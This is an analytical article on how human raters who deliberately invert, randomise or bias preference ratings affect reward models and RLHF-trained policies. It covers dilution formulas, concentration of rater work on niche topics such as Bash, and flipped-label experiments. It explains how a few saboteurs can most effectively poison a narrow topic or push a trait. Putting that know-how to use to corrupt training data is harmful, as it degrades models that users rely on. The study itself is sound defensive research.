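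Several lawsuits allege that Mercor wrongly treats its workers as independent contractors, which leaves them without most employee protections. In Europe, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints on 27 October 2026 about how Outlier monitors its workers and checks their identities. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day and that regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

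A rater with a grievance might reasonably decide that giving deliberately bad ratings is safer than protesting openly. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that people who complained together about a lower rate "took a ban". Non-disclosure agreements discourage American raters from speaking out, and Fowler noticed that the angriest people in her Slack channel began to disappear. If raters do reason this way, vendors that punish complaints could be encouraging sabotage, though there is no direct evidence that any rater has.

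Many raters have a motive, but nobody has measured how often it leads to sabotage. Interviews won't settle this, because most saboteurs have good reason to keep quiet. Mercor might be able to estimate it, since some of its raters did very similar work for $21 an hour and then for $16. If both projects included *gold questions*, which are comparisons with known answers that test the rater, Mercor could compare each rater's error rate before and after the pay cut. A rise from 10% to 20% would suggest less care. But random clicking would produce an error rate of only about 50%, so if a rater began to miss 80% of easy questions, that would be very hard to explain without intent.

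## What averaging over many raters does to a bad rating

The contractor who spoke to Cox doubted that picking bad responses made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too. Arithmetic supports this for most comparisons. If one of 300 equally busy raters inverts every choice, a preference that honest raters would have recorded as 75% comes out as 74.8%. The calculated effect is much larger when the saboteur does more than an equal share of the work, or rates a topic that few other people rate. None of these results were measured on a sabotaged model.

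### One saboteur among hundreds

Suppose honest raters choose response A over response B with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is the true gap between the two scores and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Let α be the share of ratings that saboteurs invert. If saboteurs have the same tastes as everyone else, they really prefer B with probability 1 − σ(Δ), and those are the times they choose A. Adding up the honest and the inverted ratings gives:

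recorded preference for A = (1 − α)σ(Δ) + α(1 − σ(Δ)) = α + (1 − 2α)σ(Δ)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the same formula for comparisons that someone has flipped at random. A random rating favours A half the time, so if a share α of ratings is random instead of inverted, the result is:

recorded preference for A = α/2 + (1 − α)σ(Δ)

If honest raters choose A 75% of the time on a given pair, Δ is 1.10. Two honest raters would agree about that pair 62.5% of the time, close to the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters in 2022. If saboteurs invert 5% of the ratings, the recorded preference is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.75, or 72.5%. A well-fitted reward model matches the recorded proportion, so it learns a gap of 0.97 instead of 1.10. If 5% of the ratings are random instead, the recorded preference is 73.75% and the learned gap is 1.03.

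With one inverter among 300 equal raters, the learned gap is 1.09, and the recorded preference moves by a sixth of a percentage point. Even someone who knew that the honest raters' figure was exactly 75% would need about 270,000 comparisons of this kind to distinguish that shift from chance. Bai and colleagues had about 162,000 comparisons of all kinds.

The order of the two responses survives too. Subtracting one half from both sides of the first formula gives:

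recorded preference − ½ = (1 − 2α)(σ(Δ) − ½)

The right-hand side is A's honest lead over an even split, multiplied by 1 − 2α. With 5% of ratings inverted (α = 0.05), a lead of 25 points shrinks to 22.5. The lead stays positive while α is below one half, so saboteurs who only invert their own judgement can't make B look better unless they supply most of the ratings. For random ratings the multiplier is 1 − α, so random clicking can't reverse the order, and two random ratings do as much damage as one inverted rating. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports the same pattern when labels were flipped on purpose, with the reward models' predictions moving towards 50% but not past it.

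Smaller gaps keep the policy closer to the starting model, because the penalty for moving away from it is now larger relative to the reward. In theory, the best policy depends only on the scores divided by β, the size of that penalty. Shrinking every gap from 1.10 to 0.97 therefore has the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.113. A developer who tries several values of β and keeps the one that works best would undo much of this harm, even without knowing about the saboteur.

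### The cost in extra labels

Sabotage also makes small preferences harder to detect. Suppose 52% of honest raters prefer A. A developer needs about 2,500 comparisons before that 2-point margin over 50% is twice its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move the result. If saboteurs invert 5% of the ratings, the margin falls to 1.8 points and the developer needs about 3,090 comparisons. In general, if saboteurs invert a fraction α of the ratings, detecting a small preference takes about 1/(1 − 2α)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.23 times as many at 5%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

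Chowdhury and colleagues find roughly the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels, and they extend the correction to reward models. Their result assumes that every comparison has the same probability of being flipped and that the developer knows that probability. In practice, the developer has to estimate it by trying several values.

A buyer mostly loses money. If 5% of ratings are inverted, a $500,000 contract like the one in Lambert's example would teach a reward model about as much about near-ties as $405,000 of honest ratings. Sabotage adds fewer extra comparisons when the preference is clear. If honest raters choose A 75% of the time, about 12 comparisons meet the same standard, and inverting 5% of ratings raises that number to about 16.

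### Where the simple formula fails

The guarantee about order only covers responses that raters compare directly. A reward model also ranks responses that nobody has compared with each other, by adding up the gaps between them and other responses. Inverting even 5% of ratings can put two of these responses in the wrong order, because it shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

Suppose honest raters choose X over Y 99% of the time, which is a gap of 4.60 in log-odds. They also choose W over Y 88% of the time and Z over W 88% of the time. Each of those gaps is 1.99, which puts Z 3.98 above Y and below X. If saboteurs invert 5% of the ratings, the gap between X and Y falls by 40% to 2.77, but the two smaller gaps each fall by 16% to 1.67. Z is now 3.35 above Y, so the reward model ranks Z above X. Enough direct comparisons between X and Z would correct the mistake.

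*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) describes a related weakness in the Bradley-Terry model. In its example, raters choose one response over a second 99% of the time, but choose the second over a third only 2% of the time. A slight change in the 99% figure then shifts the predicted preference between the first and third by more than 20 times as much. Preferences that strong are probably rare in matters of taste, but they are more likely when one response contains an obvious mistake.

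Reward models don't follow the formula on every pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. A reward model that matched the proportions should have predicted a close result on those pairs. But the models that Zhang and colleagues trained predicted about as strong a preference for one response as they did on pairs where the raters agreed, even when the training data included every rater's individual choice.

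This is compatible with the accurate predictions that Bai and colleagues found, because a model's predictions can be right on average over thousands of pairs even if the model hasn't learned which pairs are controversial. The dilution formula therefore predicts the average effect of sabotage across many similar pairs better than its effect on any one of them.

### A saboteur who always recognises the worse answer

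A saboteur who inverts their own judgement sometimes helps by accident. On the pair that honest raters split 75 to 25, this saboteur really prefers B a quarter of the time, and so chooses A. Someone who could always tell which response most honest raters would reject, and who always chose that one, would never make this mistake. The recorded preference for the better response would then be:

recorded preference for A = (1 − α)σ(Δ)

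At 5%, this gives 71.25% for the same pair. More importantly, sabotage can now reverse the order even when saboteurs make up far less than half the workforce. A loses its majority whenever σ(Δ) is below 1/(2(1 − α)). If 5% of ratings come from such saboteurs, the better answer loses its majority on every pair where honest raters favour it less than 52.6% of the time. If there is one such saboteur among 300 raters who all rate equally often, the threshold is 50.2%.

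The table gives the recorded preference, with the learned gap in brackets, for a pair on which the honest figures are 75% and 1.10.

| Share of ratings that are bad | Random | Inverts own judgement | Always picks the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 74.9% (1.09) | 74.8% (1.09) | 74.8% (1.09) |
| 5% | 73.75% (1.03) | 72.5% (0.97) | 71.25% (0.91) |
| 10% | 72.5% (0.97) | 70% (0.85) | 67.5% (0.73) |
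| 25% | 68.75% (0.79) | 62.5% (0.51) | 56.25% (0.25) |
| 40% | 65% (0.62) | 55% (0.20) | 45% (−0.20) |

The last column is a worst case, since no human rater could always pick the worse response on near-ties. When honest raters split 52 to 48, the "worse" response is just the slightly less popular one, and a rater can't tell which that is by reading the two. The ten people who repeated their ratings for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* couldn't reliably predict even their own choice three days later. When one response gets a sum wrong, a competent saboteur will spot the worse answer every time, but so will nearly all the honest raters. The honest preference is then close to 100%, and a saboteur who inverts their own judgement does just as much damage as one who always picks the worse response. Skill at spotting the worse response helps a saboteur most on pairs between these extremes.

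Reversing a near-tie usually does little harm, too. If a reward model gets a 52 to 48 pair the wrong way round, it rewards a response that 48% of people would have chosen anyway. The order matters more when something important depends on it, such as which chatbot tops a public leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a handful of votes can change the top of leaderboards that rank chatbots by applying the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The researchers chose which votes to remove rather than removing them at random. Inverting a vote does more damage than removing it, because it also adds a vote to the other side.

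Discarding the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, could give saboteurs more influence, though nobody has reported this happening. It removes many close calls by honest raters, but a saboteur can claim a strong preference every time. Suppose saboteurs supply 5% of the ratings on a set of close pairs, and only half of the honest ratings express a preference strong enough to keep. Discarding the rest raises the saboteurs' share to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.475), or 9.5%.

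### When three people vote

Developers who pay several people to rate each comparison usually keep the majority choice, as Zhang and colleagues note. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. All three are right in 42% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 42%.

An honest rater working alone is right 75% of the time. If one of the three raters always picks the worse response, the majority is right only when both honest raters are, which happens 56% of the time, so the developer would have done better to pay one honest rater. If the saboteur instead inverts their own judgement, the majority is right 66% of the time. If one rater clicks at random, the majority is right 75% of the time, the same as one honest rater, so the developer has paid for two extra ratings without improving accuracy.

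These figures apply to a comparison that has a saboteur among its raters. If 5% of all raters always pick the worse response and the developer assigns raters at random, about 86% of comparisons will have no saboteur among their three raters. Across the whole dataset, the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 71% for a single rating. If all raters were honest, voting would be nine points more accurate than a single rating. Making 5% of the raters saboteurs cancels almost half of that gain.

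Voting may not be the best use of the money either, even against saboteurs, because it discards the difference between a 2–1 result and a 3–0 result. On near-ties, a majority label from three ratings gives a reward model about three quarters as much information about raters' preferences as the three separate ratings would, provided the model can pool evidence from similar comparisons. This holds with or without saboteurs. Voting is more useful when a comparison is unlike anything else in the data, because other comparisons can't then correct a bad label.

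Besides counting votes, a developer can discard outlying ratings and average the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA in which three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most with each other. If those three still differed by more than 2 points, they dropped the pair; otherwise they used the rounded average. If five people rate a pair 2, 2, 1, 1 and −3, this method discards the −3.

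With only three raters, nobody's rating can be set aside in this way, but a lone saboteur still can't reverse a pair that the other two have judged correctly. If the honest ratings are 2 and 2 and the saboteur gives −3, the pair is discarded because the ratings are too far apart. If the honest ratings are 1 and 1 and the saboteur gives −1, the average rounds to zero, and Wang and colleagues don't train their reward models on ties. The saboteur can still delete data, most easily by marking a pair "Neither response is valid", because a single rating of that kind removes it. The developer loses a comparison that three or more people had been paid to rate, but the reward model isn't trained on a false preference.

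### A share of ratings, not of people

The calculation for 300 raters assumed that they all did the same amount of work. But α in the formulas is a share of ratings rather than of raters, and a few people often supply most of the ratings. In 2022, Anthropic's 20 or so busiest Mechanical Turk workers supplied an average of about 4% each of the data from that platform. If the platform supplied about 80% of the whole dataset, as Bai and colleagues say, each of these workers accounted for about 3% of the total, or some 5,000 comparisons. If InstructGPT's 40 or so raters had split the work equally, each would still have supplied about 2.5% of the ratings.

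*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper about a model that answered questions by browsing the web, reports a more extreme case. OpenAI hired 56 contractors to compare answers and demonstrate how to find them, and the top five provided around half of the data. If the comparisons were as concentrated as the data overall, a saboteur among those five would have supplied about 10% of them. Inverting every choice would have cut the learned gap on the 75% pair from 1.10 to 0.85. A saboteur with an equal share of the work, just under 2%, would have cut it to 1.05.

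Other projects have had the same problem to different degrees. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 people to try to provoke harmful responses, and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) studied three large crowdsourced image-labelling projects, in which the busiest 20% of workers did 89% to 92% of the work. But thousands of people worked on those three projects, so even a very busy worker usually did a tiny share of the work.

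More recent datasets have also had many raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one with 3,603 raters, whose median contribution was 67 comparisons from 26 conversations. The busiest rater completed 249 conversations, or about 640 comparisons at the same rate. At least half of the raters did 67 or more comparisons, so the total must be above 120,000, and the busiest rater's share can't be much more than 0.5%. Over 6,400 people worked on NVIDIA's dataset. No published figures show how evenly the thousands of contractors on OpenAI's projects divide the work.

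Paying per task can make the share of bad ratings higher than the share of bad raters, because someone who clicks at random can finish much faster than someone who reads two long responses. If 10 of 300 raters click at random and each submits three times as many ratings as an honest rater, they are 3.3% of the raters but supply 9.4% of the ratings. A saboteur who inverts choices doesn't gain this speed, because they still have to read the responses to know which one is better.

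α is lower if a rater sabotages only some of their ratings rather than all of them, just as it is higher if they do more of the work. A rater who supplies 4% of the comparisons and inverts one in ten of them adds 0.4 percentage points to the share of bad ratings. Cox's contractor may have been like this.

### A topic with four raters

A rater's share of the whole dataset can also differ greatly from their share of one subject. NVIDIA's dataset contains 40,476 pairs, of which 8,857 are about code. About 89 of the code pairs (1.0%) concern Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer's operating system, and about 97 concern Rust, another programming language. Wang and colleagues don't say how many people rated the pairs about either language. But raters of code needed experience in software engineering, and a vendor that also wanted them to know Bash would have had fewer people to choose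 from.

Suppose four people share the rating of all the Bash pairs equally, each pair gets three ratings, and one of the four is a saboteur. The saboteur then gives a quarter of the Bash ratings, which are most of what the reward model has to go on when it scores a Bash script. But the saboteur's Bash ratings make up only about one in 1,800 of the ratings in the whole dataset, and anyone who calculated their effect from that figure would wrongly conclude that it was negligible.

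If the developer trains on each rating separately and the saboteur inverts every choice, a 75% preference among honest raters is recorded as 62.5%. The learned reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.51, and near-ties take four times as many labels to resolve. If the saboteur always recognises and chooses the worse script, the recorded preference is 56.25%, and the reward model learns the wrong order for every pair on which honest raters favour the better script less than two thirds of the time. A saboteur is more likely to recognise the worse option here than on matters of taste, because an expert can often see that a command will fail.

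Majority voting doesn't help much with so few raters. If three of the four rate each pair, the saboteur is among the three on 75% of pairs. If the saboteur always picks the worse script, the majority is right on 63% of all pairs, compared with 84% if all four raters are honest.

Comparisons on other topics would provide some protection. A reward model can learn from them that people like clear explanations and dislike padding, which also applies to Bash. It also starts as a copy of a language model that was probably trained on a good deal of Bash. But comparisons about recipes and cover letters can't teach it which of two plausible scripts deletes the wrong files.

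The four raters may also divide the work unequally. If the saboteur does half of it and inverts every choice, the recorded preference is 50% on every kind of Bash pair, however much better one script is, so the reward model learns nothing from the Bash ratings.

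## Experiments with randomly flipped preferences

Researchers have tested how bad ratings affect real models by training them on existing comparisons with a random share reversed. A 20% flip rate simulates saboteurs inverting one rating in five, or raters choosing at random in two of every five comparisons. No known experiment has used ratings from an actual saboteur.

### Reward models

In 2024 Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets: Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, a safety dataset called SafeRLHF, and UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from language models. The reward models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The main measure was accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score.

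Shen and colleagues concluded that flips don't affect performance until they reach 30% to 40% of the comparisons, but their own figures are less reassuring. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because a model that guesses gets half the comparisons right. If a reward model scores 70% without flips, keeping 95.4% of that leaves it at 66.8%, a loss of about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% leaves it at 55.2%, a loss of about three quarters.

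The worst result came from Llama 2 7B, one of the two largest models, on HH. The chat version kept 92.7% of its accuracy on the same data, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

The flips also moved the reward models' predictions towards 50%, as the dilution formula predicts. This was partly an improvement, because one model trained on UltraFeedback had been overconfident. When 30% of the comparisons were flipped, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and its accuracy fell from 18.3 percentage points to 8.6.

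Accuracy also declines under DPO, where the policy's own probabilities supply the scores. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on HH. Its accuracy was 63.63% with no preferences flipped, and fell to 62.27% with 10% flipped, 61.28% with 20%, 58.54% with 30% and 55.23% with 40%. With 30% flipped, the model kept 92% of its original accuracy, which would count as robust by the standard of Shen and colleagues, but it lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. With 40% flipped, it lost more than 60% of that advantage.

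### Policies

Researchers usually measure how well the finished model writes by its win rate, because accuracy doesn't show this. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's response to another response to the same prompt. The other response normally comes from the starting model, in which case a win rate of 50% means that the judge found no overall improvement from training on the comparisons.

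The clearest measurements come from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). To control the errors, the researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its preferences as correct by definition. A 770-million-parameter model then wrote eight responses to each prompt. The researchers paired these at random, labelled the pairs with the reward model, corrupted a chosen share of the labels, and used DPO to train the smaller model on them. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for dialogue, repeating each experiment five to ten times.

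The damage grew faster as errors became more common. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The abstract mentions only the 30-point figure, which would greatly exaggerate the harm from a few saboteurs in otherwise good data. With 45% of the labels wrong, the win rate was still above 50%, so training still helped. With half the labels wrong, which is the same as choosing them all by coin flip, the trained model was worse than the one it started from.

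Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent experiment with newer models in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They flipped 20% or 40% of the human comparisons in the helpfulness part of HH and in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. They tested both DPO and ordinary reward models. To test a reward model, they had the starting model write 20 responses to a prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. GPT-5 judged the results on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the win rates for the standard training methods.

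| Model | Data | Method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HH | DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HH | Best of 20 | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | DPO | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | Best of 20 | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | Best of 20 | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
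| Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | DPO | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | Best of 20 | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Every win rate fell each time the flip rate rose. DPO's win rates fell by an average of 7 points when the flip rate went from 0 to 20%, and by another 10 when it went from 20% to 40%. All four DPO models still beat their starting models at 40%. GPT-5 seems to have been a reasonable judge, since three people who compared 100 responses from one of the models trained with 40% of preferences flipped gave that model a win rate of 62.6%, and GPT-5 gave it 62.0%.

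The 43.9% for Qwen on HH is odd, because a reward model that had learned nothing should pick a response about as good as any other, and the result is too far below 50% to be chance on 1,000 prompts. The starting model's default response, which served as the opponent, may have been better than a typical one of the 20, so that a random pick would lose more than half the time. Or the reward model may have learned to give high scores to something that GPT-5 rates poorly.

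Wu and colleagues compared their policy's responses with those that human raters had chosen, which are harder to beat than the starting model's. GPT-4 preferred the policy's response 54.36% of the time when no preferences were flipped and 49.00% of the time when 40% were flipped. These figures shouldn't be compared directly with those in the table, which measure wins against the starting model.

### Why accuracy can hold while the policy gets worse

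A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, but most policy training also uses the size of the gap. If a reward model gives A and B scores of 3 and 1, and training on flipped preferences shrinks these to 0.3 and 0.1, it still ranks them correctly, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the policy's extra reward for writing A instead of B falls from 2 to 0.2.

The effect of a smaller gap follows from what reinforcement learning tries to maximise, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose training shifts a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. The average reward rises in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and the penalty rises in proportion to:

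β · [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

Here π is a response's probability under the policy and π_ref is its probability under the starting model. At the best possible policy the two changes must be equal, since otherwise a further shift in one direction would help. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The same must hold for every pair of responses, so π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). DPO aims at the same policy.

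Shrinking the gaps therefore has the same effect as raising β. If flips multiply every gap by the same number c < 1, the exponent becomes c(r(A) − r(B))/β, so the best policy is the one honest comparisons would have produced with β/c in place of β. Flipping 20% of comparisons multiplies small gaps by about 0.6, so a developer who sets β to 0.1 gets the policy that honest data would have produced at a β of about 0.17. If 40% are flipped, c is about 0.2 and the equivalent β is 0.5.

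Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small, old model, on film reviews. When they flipped 10% or 30% of the comparisons, the policy moved less from its starting point in one pass through the data than it did with unflipped comparisons, and it gained reward more slowly.

The formula also accounts for much of the pattern that Gao and colleagues found. When only a share n of the labels were wrong, the better response won a share 1 − n of its comparisons, so the ideal learned gap was log((1 − n)/n). They set β to 0.5. Dividing the gap by 0.5 doubles it, so the odds of writing the better response become ((1 − n)/n)². A policy that started out equally likely to write either response would then write the better one:

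- 99% of the time with 10% of labels wrong
- 94% with 20% wrong
- 84% with 30% wrong
- 69% with 40% wrong
- 50% with half of them wrong

The drop at each step grows from 5 points to 19. This probability isn't a win rate, so the numbers don't have to match those that Gao and colleagues measured, but both measures fall slowly at first and then quickly.

The calculation doesn't explain all of the damage, though. It predicts that the policy will do as well as its starting model when half the labels are wrong, but Gao and colleagues found that it did worse. Shrinkage should also matter much less when β is small. At a β of 0.1, the odds in the same calculation are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ when 40% of labels are wrong, so the policy would still write the better response 98% of the time. Wu and colleagues used a β of 0.1 on HH, but their policy's win rate still fell by more than 5 points. On the film reviews,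 they lowered β to compensate for 40% flips and still couldn't match the model trained on unflipped data.

Chance probably accounts for part of the remaining damage. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its scores contain errors. Flips shrink the real gaps between scores but don't shrink the errors much. Suppose 75% of honest raters choose A over B, which makes the true gap 1.10, and chance typically moves the learned gap by 0.3 in either direction. Without flips, the reward model would almost never score B higher. With 20% of preferences flipped, the gap is 0.62 and it would do so about 2% of the time. With 40% flipped, the gap is 0.20 and it would do so about a quarter of the time. A lower β can't help with this because it magnifies the errors along with the real gaps.

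This also explains why accuracy holds up for so long and then falls. Shrinking the gaps slightly rarely changes the order of two responses, except on close pairs. But once the gaps are about as small as the errors, many pairs change order at once.

Memorising the flipped comparisons could do further damage. Training adjusts the model most on comparisons where the recorded choice is unexpected, which include many of the flipped ones. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO overfits the flipped comparisons, so the model learns individual wrong answers instead of averaging them with similar comparisons. They trained their models for three passes through the data, which gave the models more opportunity to memorise wrong answers.

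Accuracy can mislead even without flips, because it counts every comparison equally. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained several variants of DPO on UltraFeedback. One variant got 79.97% of the test comparisons right and beat ordinary DPO on 57.8% of prompts. Another got only 71.09% right but beat ordinary DPO on 62.4%. The more accurate variant did better on comparisons where the two responses were close in quality and worse where they were far apart. Mistakes on the far-apart pairs do more harm, because they can train the policy to write much worse responses.

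The judge in that experiment was a larger reward model that agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time, so the difference of less than 5 points in win rate isn't conclusive. But the less accurate variant also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of chatbot responses. Finding out whether bad ratings have harmed a model therefore requires testing the model itself, because the reward model's accuracy could stay high while the policy gets worse, or fall without much harm to the policy.

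### When smaller scores do no harm

Some methods, such as best-of-n sampling, use only the order of the scores. Shrinking the scores uniformly, for example by multiplying them all by 0.6, leaves the same response on top, so the losses in the best-of-20 rows of the table must come from changes in the order of the responses. At a flip rate of 20%, these losses averaged 4 points, compared with 7 for DPO. Both methods lost about 10 more points when the flip rate rose to 40%.

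That is roughly what one would expect if moderate flipping mainly shrinks the gaps and heavier flipping also scrambles the order. But the evidence is weak, because DPO differs from best-of-20 sampling in many other ways. For Qwen on HH, best-of-20 sampling actually lost slightly more than DPO at 20%.

Reward normalisation can also undo the shrinkage, even if the developer doesn't know that any preferences were flipped. Before reinforcement learning, the developer can divide all the scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If flips have cut every gap between scores to 60% of its proper size, the standard deviation has shrunk by the same proportion, so the division cancels the change.

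GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, usually normalizes scores separately for each prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, the higher-scoring response always gets the same positive number and the other always gets the same negative number, whether the original scores differed by 3 or 0.03.

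Wang and colleagues ran GRPO with two responses per prompt, using Qwen-3-1.7B and HH. The win rate was 55.0% with no preferences flipped, 54.0% with 20% flipped and 48.5% with 40% flipped. If they used the algorithm in its normal form, shrinkage can't have caused the drop at 40%. The 1-point loss at 20% is small enough to be chance, but the policy had gained so little from honest data that there wasn't much for the flips to undo.

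Normalisation restores only the scale of the scores. It can't correct a pair the reward model has ranked in the wrong order, and it can make the mistake more harmful by turning a tiny gap into a large one. Dividing all the scores by a single number also won't help if the flips are concentrated in one subject, because the gaps in that subject will still be too small compared with the rest. Even evenly spread flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, so neither normalisation nor a lower β can fully restore the original scores.

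DPO has no separate scores to normalise. A developer can lower β instead, but must usually retrain the model to find out whether that helped. Gao and colleagues found that raising β didn't help, and in some cases made the results worse. This fits the formula, since flips already act like a higher β.

### From flipped datasets to a real workforce

Datasets with a flip rate of "0%" already contain mistakes by honest raters, except where researchers define the correct labels themselves, as Gao and colleagues did. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both note this about their own data. They also found that training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels beat ordinary DPO even with no added flips, as one would expect if HH and TL;DR already contained many wrong labels.

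Flipping a choice that was already wrong makes it right, so random flips raise the total error rate by less than the percentage of choices flipped. By the dilution formula, if a quarter of the choices in HH were already wrong, flipping 20% would raise the error rate to 35%, and flipping 40% would raise it to 45%. The true error rate is unknown, and many honest disagreements are matters of taste, but a quarter is plausible. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that between 19% and 37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong when measured against a more trusted source.

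The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of saboteurs. If they invert 5% of the ratings in a dataset where 25% of the choices are already wrong, the share of wrong choices rises to 27.5%. Based on Gao and colleagues' results, that increase would lower the win rate by less than 2.5 points. If only one of 300 equally busy raters inverted their ratings, the win rate would fall by less than 0.17 points. To detect even a 0.17-point drop, a developer would need about 700,000 test prompts for each of two models, one trained with the saboteur's ratings and one without, whereas Wang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts.

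These estimates come from small models. Gao and colleagues' policy had fewer than a billion parameters, and the largest model in any of the flip experiments had 7 billion. The datasets are also old and consist mostly of everyday dialogue and Reddit summaries, which are much easier to judge than the specialist work that vendors now sell. A larger model might average out errors better or memorise them more easily, and the results so far don't settle which is more likely. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model lost slightly less under DPO than the smaller one, but Shen and colleagues got their worst result from a 7-billion-parameter model.

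The experiments also spread their flips across the whole dataset, whereas a real saboteur's bad ratings would be confined to the prompts that person received. Gao and colleagues made errors more common when the two responses were close, and found no significant difference at the same overall error rate. Wang and colleagues also made errors depend on how close the responses were, using Qwen on HH, and DPO's win rates were 68.7% and 56.4%, compared with 68.2% and 58.2% for evenly spread flips. Neither experiment tested errors that came from one person, concerned one subject, or all favoured the same kind of response.

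## When bad ratings point the same way

Random flips weaken a reward model's preferences but don't usually give it new ones. Some flips may favour longer responses and others shorter ones, so over thousands of pairs they don't give the model a preference about length. In *directed sabotage*, the bad ratings all push the model the same way, for example on one topic or towards one trait, so the errors add up instead of cancelling.

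Suppose 300 raters each judge the same number of response pairs, and the responses in each pair differ mainly in length. Ten of the raters are saboteurs, and the other 290 are honest and split evenly between long and short. If five saboteurs always choose the longer response and five always choose the shorter, the longer response still wins 50% of the time. If all ten always choose the longer response, it wins 51.7% of the time.

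The reward model learns a gap of 0.067 in favour of the longer response. The best policy depends on this gap divided by β, so even a small gap can matter when β is small. With β at 0.1, a policy that started out equally likely to write either response would end up writing the longer one 66% of the time. With only one saboteur among the 300, it would do so about 52% of the time.

More generally, if honest raters choose the response with some trait with probability p, and a share α of ratings always favours the trait:

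recorded preference for the trait = (1 − α)p + α

This is the same formula as for a saboteur who always recognises the worse answer, but it applies to a trait instead of quality. When two responses are close in quality, nobody could recognise the worse one every time, but anyone can see which is longer, and most people can see which flatters the user.

The saboteurs have the most effect where honest raters have no strong view. If only 25% of honest raters chose the longer response, the ten saboteurs would raise its recorded share to 27.5%, and the best policy at the same β would still almost never write it. Lowering β can undo part of the harm from random flips, but it makes directed sabotage worse because it magnifies the false preference along with the real one.

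### Correlated errors and shared bias

Raters who aren't saboteurs can also err in the same direction, for example because they read the same confusing guidelines or work to the same deadline. These shared errors can make the average rating less precise and also bias it by an amount that more ratings won't reduce.

To see the loss of precision, suppose that n raters judge the same thing, that the error in each rating has variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. (This σ² measures spread and has nothing to do with the function σ in the Bradley-Terry formula.) The variance of the sum is n variances of σ² plus n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives:

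variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If ρ is zero, the variance is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many raters there are.

If 200 raters are each equally likely to choose either response, σ is 50 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the recorded preference is 3.5 points. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.1, the standard error is 16.2 points, about the same as for ten independent raters. Hiring a million more raters with the same correlation would lower it only to 15.8 points.

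Raters from other groups would help more, if their errors are unrelated to the first group's. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, give as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation for people who rate language models, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

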